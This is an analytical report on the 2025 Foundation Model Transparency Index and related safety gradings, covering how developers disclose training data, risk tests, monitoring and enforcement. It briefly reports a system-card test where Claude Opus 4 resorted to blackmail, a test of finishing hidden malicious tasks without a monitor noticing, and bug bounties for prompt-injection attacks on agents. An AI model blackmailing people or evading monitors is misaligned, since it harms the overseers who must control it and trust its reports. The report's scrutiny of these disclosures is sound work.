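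Seven companies agreed to write a report answering the 100 questions within four to six weeks. In 2024, 14 of 19 had agreed. The Index team wrote the reports itself for six companies that it considered too important to leave out. It did not score the other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had declined to write reports. One company told the team that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scorers all do.

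For the six reports it wrote itself, the team searched company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. It also used an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, to run the same searches. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant. People checked everything it found and decided all the scores, including Anthropic's.

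Two team members then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the other 138 by discussion. That is more than ten disagreements per company, so a gap as small as the two points between Google and Amazon means very little.

In August the team began sending companies their draft scores. Companies had a week for a first response, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. Wan and colleagues report that this raised scores by 9.7 points on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. This stage corrects mistakes and lets companies publish facts that the team could not have found. It also favours companies that put staff time into it, and the average gain is larger than the final gap between Anthropic and Amazon.

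The team sent the finished reports back for a last check and published them with a reason for each score. Kevin Klyman, a lead author, joined Google in October 2025. The paper states that the team had finalised every score before then, that Klyman took no further part, and that another lead author, Rishi Bommasani, independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. It also discloses that Bommasani helped write the EU's Code of Practice and that the Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM.

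### One question, two answers

The first indicator covers how the developer got the data that went into its model. The instructions list six methods: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, collecting data from the company's own products, licensing data, having people create or label it, and generating it with AI models. A seventh category is for anything else. In the sample answer, the company names the methods it uses and rules out others.

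OpenAI answered with a sentence from the system card for o3, the model the team used to score the company. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company wrote that it had trained the model on diverse datasets, including public information from the internet, information it gets through partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The team gave the answer a 0 because it did not make the exact methods clear.

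Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records a score of 1 for a fairly similar passage in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. The card listed public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and contractors, data from users who had opted in, and "data we generated internally at Anthropic". It also described the company's web crawler.

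The difference in scores is defensible because OpenAI's sentence does not specify whether the company crawled the web or downloaded existing datasets, and it does not mention data made by AI models. But the team inferred that a model had generated Anthropic's internal data, which Anthropic did not say outright. OpenAI also named its crawler two questions later and received a point there. A slightly stricter or more lenient scorer could have given both companies the same mark.

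A company can get a point without disclosing the relevant information. For example, it can get the point for how it pays for licensed data by stating that its contracts forbid it to say. Anthropic got 0 on that question because it called the information proprietary without citing a contract. A company also gets the point for data labour if it says it doesn't know the pay and working conditions of its data workers. These rules avoid penalising companies for information they can't obtain or share.

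### The 2025 scores

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models and who wrote each report.

| Company | Model scored | 2025 score | 2024 score | Weights | First draft of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 64 | Open | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 56 | Closed | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 75 | Open | Company |
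| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 51 | Closed | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 47 | Closed | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 41 | Closed | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 49 | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Not scored | Open | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 60 | Open | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Not scored | Open | Index team |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | 55 | Closed | Index team |
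| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Not scored | Closed | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Not scored | Closed | Index team |

One passage in the paper gives scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, which differ from those in the table. Only the table's scores average to the published 40.69.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, and earned every upstream point. Mistral and Midjourney earned no upstream points. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency mostly reflects how much a company cares about it, since market conditions neither force companies to disclose nor prevent them from disclosing.

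The companies' situations differ more than that conclusion implies. IBM said one of its Granite 3 models cost about $10 million to build, and Writer said its own cost $7 million to $8 million. A training run of 10^26 operations, the usual threshold for a frontier model, would cost far more. Google argues that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. The argument may be self-serving, but a company at the frontier has more to lose from such a disclosure than IBM does. IBM was also missing from METR's December 2025 list of companies with a published safety framework, although it had promised one at Seoul. A company can therefore lead the index without having met its Seoul commitments.

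### How much of the fall is real?

The average score fell by 17.3 points between 2024 and 2025. The set of companies, the questions, and what the companies disclosed all changed over the same period.

Changes in which developers were scored lowered the average between the 2024 and 2025 editions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covered 14 developers. The 2025 edition dropped five of them, which were Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI, and the BigCode project run with Hugging Face and ServiceNow. These five had averaged about 63. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Losing the first group lowered the average by about 2.7 points, and adding the second lowered it by another 8.5.

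The remaining 6.1 points come from the nine companies that the team scored in both years. Their combined total fell from 498 to 443, and their average from 55.3 to 49.2. A footnote in the paper lists declines for Mistral (37 points), Meta (29), OpenAI (14), Google (6), Anthropic (5) and Amazon (2), an average of 15.5. It omits AI21 Labs, which fell by 9, and the two companies that improved, IBM (up 31) and Writer (up 16).

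| Group | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored (14, then 13) | 58 | 40.7 | −17.3 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven of those that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| The five Frontier Model Forum members among the nine | 49.6 | 38.4 | −11.2 |

The third row leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The change in that row is small because IBM and Writer together gained 47 points, which offset most of the 60 that the other five lost. The last row is the most relevant for frontier developers, and it shows a substantial fall.

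It is much harder to say how much of that fall comes from changes to the questions. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while the team adapted 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for after the initial training stage. Other questions became easier. For example, companies now have to name only their five largest sources of data.

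Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 questions would have separated the two effects better, but the paper includes no such scores. This rescoring would still have been unfair to companies on the new topics, because nobody had asked about them in 2024.

Some companies clearly disclosed less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the size of its training data and how much computing power and energy it used. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that set out the kinds of harmful behaviour it wanted the model to avoid, but no such report for Llama 4. In 2024 OpenAI pointed to a detailed account of how it finds and punishes misuse, from warnings to bans, but the system card for o3 has far less on the subject.

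Mistral's score fell for partly different reasons. The team scored the company on an open model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, so it lost points for changing the type of model it sells as well as for its disclosures. Mistral also stopped writing its own report.

The stricter questions alone probably don't explain the largest falls. Meta and IBM were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart a year later, after answering the same new questions. So there is good evidence that several large developers became less open, but not that the industry as a whole did by close to 17 points.

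The 2024 average was also a high baseline, because companies could publish new information in their reports that year and did so on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2023 the team had used only information that was already public. Six companies appear in all three editions, and their average rose from 35.8 in 2023 to 53.8 in 2024, then fell to 43.0 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second among those six in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025.

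### Which companies score higher

Wan and colleagues compare several types of company. IBM is in the higher-scoring group in every comparison below, so the last column shows how much of each gap remains without it.

| Higher-scoring group | Average | Compared with | Average | Gap | Gap without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight flagship model (5) | 50.0 | Closed (8) | 34.9 | 15.1 | 3.9 |
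| Sells mainly to businesses (4) | 68.0 | Sells to businesses and consumers (7) | 30.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 |
| Outside the Frontier Model Forum (8) | 42.1 | Members (5) | 38.4 | 3.7 | −3.8 |
| Signed the EU Code of Practice, at least in part (8) | 45.0 | Did not sign (5) | 33.8 | 11.2 | 4.1 |
| Based in the United States (9) | 43.0 | Based elsewhere (4) | 35.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrote its own report (7) | 54.1 | Index team wrote it (6) | 25.0 | 29.1 | 22.3 |

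Most of the gaps shrink to a few points or reverse when IBM is excluded. With 13 companies, even how a single company is classified can create or remove a pattern. For example, the paper compares established technology firms with start-ups, and describes xAI as an established firm because it now includes the social network X. Under that classification, established firms average 41.0 and start-ups 40.4. If xAI counts as a start-up, the averages are 46.4 and 37.1.

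Publishing a model's weights doesn't lead all developers to disclose other information about their models, even though they have less reason to hide a design that anyone can download. Among open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs average 80.5 on the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 29.7. The company Writer came second with a closed model.

**Business and consumer focus.** Companies that sell mainly to other businesses score much higher, even when IBM is excluded. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products on it. That is plausible, and IBM's advertising does appeal to such worries, but the pattern depends on three companies. Amazon, the fourth in the group, scored 39, two points below Google, which sells to both businesses and consumers. The two companies that sell mainly to consumers,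 Meta and Midjourney, average 22.5.

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked fourth to seventh and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same mark on 85 of the 100 questions, and Anthropic earned a point on all but two of the questions where OpenAI did. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. The members are large companies with valuable secrets and many lawyers, so they might give similar answers even if they didn't belong to the Forum.

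The EU Code of Practice came out midway through the project, and Wan and colleagues think it had not yet influenced the scores. Companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign it. Mistral, the only EU-based company in the table, signed in full and scored 18.

These comparisons cannot show what makes a company transparent. Nobody assigned companies to groups, and the groups overlap so much that 13 cases are too few to separate their effects. For instance, all four companies that sell mainly to businesses also wrote their own reports.

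### How much effort counts

There is better evidence that a company raises its score by writing its own report, because the mechanism is partly visible. The company can disclose information that outsiders could not find, such as how it organises the teams that build its models. On 59% of the upstream questions, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

But companies willing to write a report may also be more open in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six questions about things they could find without a company's help, such as open weights or a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, against 3.5 for the others. So they were somewhat more open to begin with, but their lead on these questions was only about 30%, while their total scores were more than twice as high as the others'.

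Writing its own report did not guarantee a developer a high score. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own, and their scores average 35.7, about ten points below Anthropic's. The team wrote the first draft of Anthropic's report, though Anthropic engaged extensively with the team after seeing its initial marks.

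## What developers disclose about risk assessment and monitoring after release

Eleven of the 100 questions in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index concern how a developer assesses and reduces risk before release, and seven concern how it monitors for problems afterwards. On average, companies earned 32% of the points for assessing risks, 37% for safeguards and 43% for monitoring, compared with 69% for describing the release itself, a category that includes easy items such as publishing terms of use.

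### Risk tests and safeguards

The scores below are for 2025 models such as Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5. Wan and colleagues name the companies for most rows. For the rows on the list of risks, pre-release testers and theft of model weights, the names follow from each company's total for the group.

| What the company discloses | Companies (of 13) | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| The risks it considered | 9 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, Writer |
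| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 | IBM |
| Outsiders who evaluated the model before release | 2 | IBM, Writer |
| Parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| The safeguards it added after initial training | 8 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Writer |
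| Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 | Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 | None |
| How it protects the weights from theft | 8 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer |
| Its risk thresholds | 7 | Not Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI or one unnamed company |

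The two rows on outside evaluators are the least reliable. Anthropic oddly has no point for disclosing who evaluated its model before release, even though it told the index team that the American and British government institutes had early access to Claude 4, and its system card describes Apollo Research's test of an early version. The team may have required more than names, or the paper may have swapped the two rows' results, and the companies' totals fit either explanation.

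In the rest of the table, most companies list the risks they considered and the safeguards they added, but far fewer publish measurements of either. Google earned its only point for risks by listing them. The team required results at the time of release, so Google probably lost the point for risk tests because its Gemini 2.5 model card came late.

All the companies except Midjourney published tests of their models' abilities, three times as many as published tests of risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that good results on ability help to sell a model, while a published risk could help a customer who later sues. That incentive is hard to remove through voluntary requests, because a company that tests thoroughly and reports everything gives a future plaintiff the most evidence.

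A point for risk tests shows little about which risks the company tested for. IBM, the only company with all five risk points, reported scores for seven harms: leaking personal information, deception, explicit content, discrimination, harmful information, violence and substance abuse. Scores ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, with higher scores being better. Wan and colleagues quote results labelled Granite 3.0, although the model they scored was Granite 3.3.

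Anthropic earned the same point with very different tests. According to Stanford CRFM's report on the company, the Claude 4 system card included a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, and a measure of how often a model could complete a hidden malicious task without making a monitoring model suspicious. The card also reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one test. IBM scored higher, but a reader worried about the catastrophes that safety frameworks cover would learn much more from Anthropic's card.

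The question on thresholds is also scored leniently. A company earns the point by explaining which harmful outcomes it scores, roughly how it scores them, and what result would make it block, delay or change a release, or by stating that it has no explicit thresholds. Anthropic's answer included a threshold, which it has since replaced, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The scorers did not judge whether that threshold was sensible.

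Disclosure about the security of model weights has improved. An earlier check by some of the same researchers found that 11 of the 16 companies that had made security promises to the Biden administration had published nothing about them by the end of 2024. Part of the improvement came from companies writing new disclosures for the index. Wan and colleagues think the detail they ask for would weaken security little or not at all, though companies often object that describing their security helps thieves. Anthropic and Google gave enough detail for this question, though both cite security when they decline to answer others.

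### Why outsiders can rarely repeat the tests

Anyone can download the questions in a public test, but a model's score also depends on the instructions it is given, the tools it may use and how the answers are marked. Anthropic told the index team that it used standard tests available online. The team gave it no point for reproducibility because the company had not published its code and prompts. On one test of customer-service tasks, for example, Anthropic had added text to the instructions that encouraged Claude to make better use of its reasoning. An outsider who left that text out might get a lower score without knowing why.

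Only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough detail for others to repeat their capability tests. Only IBM did so for its risk tests, and no developer did so for tests of its safeguards.

Readers with access to a test's code can find faults that they could not infer from a score, such as the variable name that gave away part of the answer in one of OpenAI's biology tests.

Some material, such as marked answers on making a pathogen, is too dangerous to publish. IBM's tests of violence and discrimination are less dangerous to release. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer could publish its scoring rules and a few harmless samples, and let a trusted outsider run the rest. But ten of the twelve companies that published tests of ordinary abilities such as coding withheld the code or prompts, and the need for secrecy about weapons doesn't explain that.

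No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities. A model trained on a test's questions can answer them from memory. Suppose a company tests its model on 200 questions, 40 of which were in the training data with their answers. The model gets all 40 right, plus 96 (60%) of the other 160, so the company reports a score of 136 out of 200, or 68%. A rival's model that wasn't trained on any of the questions scores 64%. It looks weaker, but it is better at answering new questions.

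If Larkfield reported the 20% overlap, a reader could work out the worst-case score. Removing the 40 overlapping questions leaves 96 right answers out of 160, or 60%. Without the overlap figure, the reader can't correct the score.

The index question covers only tests of ability, but overlap between training and test data can be more harmful in tests of safeguards. Suppose Larkfield tests a model on 100 dangerous requests, 50 of which it had already used to train the model to refuse. The model refuses all 50 of those and 30 of the 50 new ones. Larkfield publishes a refusal rate of 80%, but the model will refuse only 60% of the requests that people write themselves. The error is safer in a test of dangerous knowledge, where memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is.

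To earn this point, a company had to report the overlap between training and test data for every capability test it published and explain its method, such as searching the training data for matching strings of words. Doing this for nine tests out of ten earned no credit. The zero therefore doesn't prove that no developer measures overlap, but Anthropic's entry, at least, records no information on the subject.

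### What the newer system cards add

These scores all describe documents more than a year old. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that turns developers' documents into trading cards for comparing models, has 28 entries, 24 of them for models released in 2026. They include Grok 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5, from two companies that earned no points for risks in 2025. A card's existence is not evidence of its quality, and nobody has yet scored these documents against the 100 questions.

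OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which Free Systems puts at about 28,000 words, gives some of the detail on method that the 2025 index found lacking. However, its three newer biology tests rely on unpublished laboratory data, so outsiders cannot repeat them from the card. To deal with overlap between test material and training data, OpenAI tested Astra on hacking targets it could not have memorised. This is a better remedy than publishing the percentage of overlap, provided the targets are new, but readers have to trust OpenAI on that.

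Anthropic has moved much of its argument about severe risks into its Risk Reports. The contents list of an earlier Anthropic report has a chapter for each danger, covering how the harm could occur, which models are relevant, what they can do, what protections exist and how large the remaining risk is. In the chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, the protections include real-time filters, later review of conversations, access limits and a bug bounty. The report therefore shows which safeguard addresses which risk, a point on which eight companies failed in 2025. This doesn't guarantee that the evidence supports the conclusion, as METR found when it reviewed the survey of 16 employees.

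### Reporting channels and what they find

After a model's release, millions of people try things that no tester thought of. The seven monitoring questions mix two kinds of disclosure, publishing a way for people to report problems and publishing the problems themselves.

| Question | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty | A channel: rewards for outsiders who find flaws in the model |
| Disclosure of flaws | A channel: a clear process for reporting them |
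| Protection for good-faith researchers | A rule: when the company would take legal action against people who test its model |
| Security incidents | Results: whether the company discloses major incidents |
| Misuse incidents | Results: whether the company discloses cases of misuse |
| Work with governments | A practice: whether the company coordinates evaluations with public bodies after release |
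| User feedback | Both: a way to send feedback, and a summary of the main kinds received |

For this group of questions, the paper gives each company's total but not which questions it satisfied. IBM satisfied all seven and Writer six. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI satisfied none, so at most nine companies satisfied any one question. Publishing model weights is a weak excuse for scoring zero, even though it prevents Alibaba and DeepSeek from monitoring every copy of their models, because IBM publishes weights too. Midjourney and xAI did not release the weights of their scored models.

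Even the questions about results can be ambiguous. The team calls the two incident questions "reporting protocols" but defines them by whether the company discloses incidents. A company might therefore earn a point for promising to report incidents without having published any, so IBM's perfect score is not evidence that it has published more incidents than other companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had bug bounties, but only OpenAI earned the point. Anthropic ran its programme through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for security flaws, and said the programme covered Claude Opus 4. The team withheld the point because the terms were not public, so researchers could not tell in advance which discoveries would count.

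Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page also lists a form for reporting security flaws and an email address for reporting safety problems, including tricks that get past a model's safeguards. In March 2026, OpenAI added a bounty for safety problems. According to SecurityWeek, the bounty pays up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems and covers products that act on a user's behalf, such as OpenAI's Atlas browser and its programming agent Codex.

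A bug bounty's rules limit what it can find. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts attacks that use hidden text to take over someone's agent only if they work at least half the time. This threshold helps OpenAI limit the number of reports its staff investigate and exclude attacks that may have worked only by chance. But attackers can try repeatedly, and an attack that succeeds one time in ten, which would not qualify, has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

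All these channels send information to the company. The public learns from them only if the company reports how many people wrote in, what they found and whether it fixed the problems. If a bounty has received no serious reports, the model may be robust, the rewards may be too small or the rules may exclude the important flaws.

Some companies publish what their monitoring catches. By July 2025, Anthropic had issued one comprehensive report on misuse, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Anthropic's report described real attempts to exploit Claude for malicious purposes, how the company detected them and how it responded. Such cases are useful to other developers, who may face the same people. They also show that the monitoring can catch some misuse, but not how much it misses, and the company chooses which cases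 to publish.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that 133 million exchanges with contractors ran without the filters meant to stop help with biological weapons. The figure measures exposure, since it counts every exchange, including harmless ones. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. But none of the seven monitoring questions clearly covers a safeguard that fails inside the company without known misuse or a break-in, so a developer could hide such a failure and still get full marks.

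### Usage, impact and enforcement

Reports of misuse are hard to interpret without figures on enforcement and on how much people use a model and for what. If a company bans 1,000 accounts for attempted cyberattacks one year and 2,000 the next, attempts may have become more common, or the company may have doubled its number of users or improved its detection.

The table gives the points that each company earned for disclosures about what happens after release.

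| Company | Monitoring (of 7) | Usage data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) | Usage rules and enforcement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Writer | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Amazon | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Google | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Meta | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
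| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Writer's perfect score of five for usage data is misleading because readers still don't learn how people use its model. Wan and colleagues write that no company provides detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM, which sell to businesses, stated that they lack information from their customers about how intensively those customers use the models and for what. Such a statement can earn points, which probably explains Writer's score.

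OpenAI runs one of the most widely used AI services, but its only point for usage data in the index was for its policy on keeping and deleting users' data. Anthropic missed that point because it did not explain how a deletion request affects models in training, but it earned three others. It has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations and a series of reports on the economic tasks people give to Claude. The reports list the 30 countries with the largest shares of use. Anthropic did not disclose the number of queries, which the index also scores, so outsiders can see what share of recorded use goes to a type of task but can't work out how many queries that share represents.

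The seven questions on impact are mostly about customers. They cover the main products that use the model, the number of people using them, the split between consumers and businesses, and the largest business and government users. Only one question is about the model's effects, and it covers benefits but not harms. Anthropic earned that point with a customer's story about a tutoring service for schools in Africa, which reported learning gains equal to a year's progress.

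Anthropic declined to name its largest business customers. When the team asked for the leading outside products built on Claude, the company replied that it was "unclear how this relates to AI safety". That objection is fair for some of these questions, since a list of five large customers is little help in judging whether a model is dangerous. The number of users is more useful because it indicates how many people a fault could affect.

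All 13 companies disclose what users may and may not do with their models. Fewer disclose how they enforce those rules. The index has separate questions for a company's enforcement methods and for statistics on how often it acts. Anthropic was the only company to earn all five points in this group of questions, so it must have published some enforcement figures. Meta earned only the two points that every company got, so it satisfied neither enforcement question. Its Llama 4 is an open model that anyone can run on their own computers, where Meta can't see violations or block users.

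### The move from public to private disclosure

In the spring of 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies helped to found, looked at the same problem. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* tracks how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models. Nine of them are also in the 2025 index. The other four are Cohere, Microsoft, Stability AI and the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit.

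For their study, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, they examined four practices and divided them into 19 processes, which are activities that help a developer adopt a practice. They then graded progress from 2025 to 2026, separately for the organisations that lead in each practice and for the rest.

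| Practice | Progress by the leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on usage | Significant | Limited in one version of the table, moderate in another |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and violations of policy | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

These grades measure progress, so an organisation that began with almost nothing could improve a lot and still disclose little. They are also much coarser than the index's yes-or-no scores, and the usage grade is hard to rely on because its entries conflict. The gaps Pratt and Tanjaya found are more useful than the grades.

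Partnership on AI concludes that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate with AI, but nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. Some developers voluntarily report security incidents, which helps others detect threats sooner, but they often overlook wider harm to users and society. They also put more effort into collecting feedback on security risks than on other safety concerns. OpenAI, for example, offers rewards for reports of hijacked agents.

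Developers could collect some of the missing figures. The study found that those that host their own models can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. Anthropic's published analyses are an example. Tracking use is harder for developers of open models, and Partnership on AI reports that practical difficulties with the existing guidance reduce how much these developers report.

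The study also warns that voluntary promises and recent laws increasingly call for developers to share information privately. The Future of Life Institute recorded two such promises in July 2025. Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level. Google DeepMind wrote that it "aims to share information" with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a serious risk that the company had not mitigated. Neither promise obliges the company to tell the public at the same time.

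Private reporting is sensible for an unfixed flaw, because publishing it would help attackers first. It also lets a company give a regulator details about customers or weapons that it could not responsibly publish. The case for secrecy is much weaker for aggregate figures, because they would give an attacker very little. Such figures include the number of accounts banned for each kind of misuse, the number of serious incidents and the share of safety reports that led to a fix.

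Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure alone can't create trust and accountability, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports this argument. If OpenAI had admitted the weakness in its monitoring only to an official, rather than in a public system card, any challenge would have depended on that official noticing the problem and deciding to act.

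## What safety grades add and what no index can show

A company can earn a high transparency score by describing weak safety work in detail. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an attempt to grade the safety work as well. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July 2026, and it was still the latest on the institute's website in early December.

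The index covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Ten of its 37 indicators, which are grouped into six domains, concern information sharing. Many of the others concern a company's conduct or its models' behavior, such as its response to serious incidents and its models' results on public safety tests. The institute's staff also use news reports, which can show where a company's conduct differs from its policy. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The transparency index measures only whether a company discloses such a policy.

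### How the panel graded

In April 2026 the institute sent each company a 35-question survey about matters companies rarely make public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside reviewers (six academics and the head of an advocacy group) then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades, giving each equal weight. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

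| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
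| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The other three domains are current harms, governance and existential safety. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more capable AI.

The scores are more informative than the letters, which the institute appears to round down. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the table, but 2.3 would have been a C+, and the institute's report lists the company's grade as a C+ in one sentence. Alibaba's letter grade is at least as good as Z.ai's in every domain, yet Z.ai ranks one place higher because its score is 0.01 higher.

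A letter grade also depends heavily on what the grader counts as a pass. SaferAI supplied the indicators for the frameworks domain, and its researchers had given Anthropic's framework 34% in December 2025. The institute's panel later gave Anthropic a B-. Anthropic revised its policy between the two assessments, partly by weakening its pledge to pause, but most of the difference probably comes from the different grading scales.

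### What the panel found on outside testing and audits

The institute's grading sheets list who tested each company's leading model before release, and on what terms.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review; financial ties not specified |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, the British and American government institutes | OpenAI offers payment, which some decline; publishing pre-release results needs its approval |
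| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Google pays, and decides what its model card includes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight firms, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | Financial ties and freedom to publish not specified |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not specified | Not specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, according to Z.ai | None |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral | No public mention | No public mention |

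OpenAI and Google reported that no outside tester had continuous access for more than three weeks. Both said that payment never depends on the findings, but the panel thought that paying testers limited the testers' independence.

OpenAI disclosed that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. In its summary, the institute describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose this timing, but its grading sheet also has an answer for Meta, whose outside tests finished before broad internal use.

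The index has a separate indicator for independent review of a company's own safety tests. To satisfy it, a company must have outsiders check whether the tests were accurate and good enough, and whether the company interpreted the results correctly. The entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned".

That entry is misleading for Anthropic. METR had reviewed the company's argument about sabotage in March and its argument about automated research in May, both before the institute's deadline. Those reviews concerned earlier models, so the entry may be correct for Claude Opus 4.7, but the panel was grading the company. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The remark about audits is fair, because METR hardly examined Anthropic's conduct, but the one about its external footprint is too harsh.

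Elsewhere the institute was more generous, listing "commitments for third-party audits" among Anthropic's strengths, although by then the company had replaced its promise of a yearly review with a promise to "work towards" reviews. The panel also noted that Google DeepMind had no formal audit. The institute advised Google to get an independent audit and Meta to set up a way of auditing its framework.

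### A campaigning institute and a worried panel

The institute campaigns on AI risk. When it released the grades, its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios also noted that several panel members, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, have significant concerns about advanced AI. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

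Some of the indicators reflect the institute's position too. Companies earn credit on one for answering the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could reject that call and still test its models carefully.

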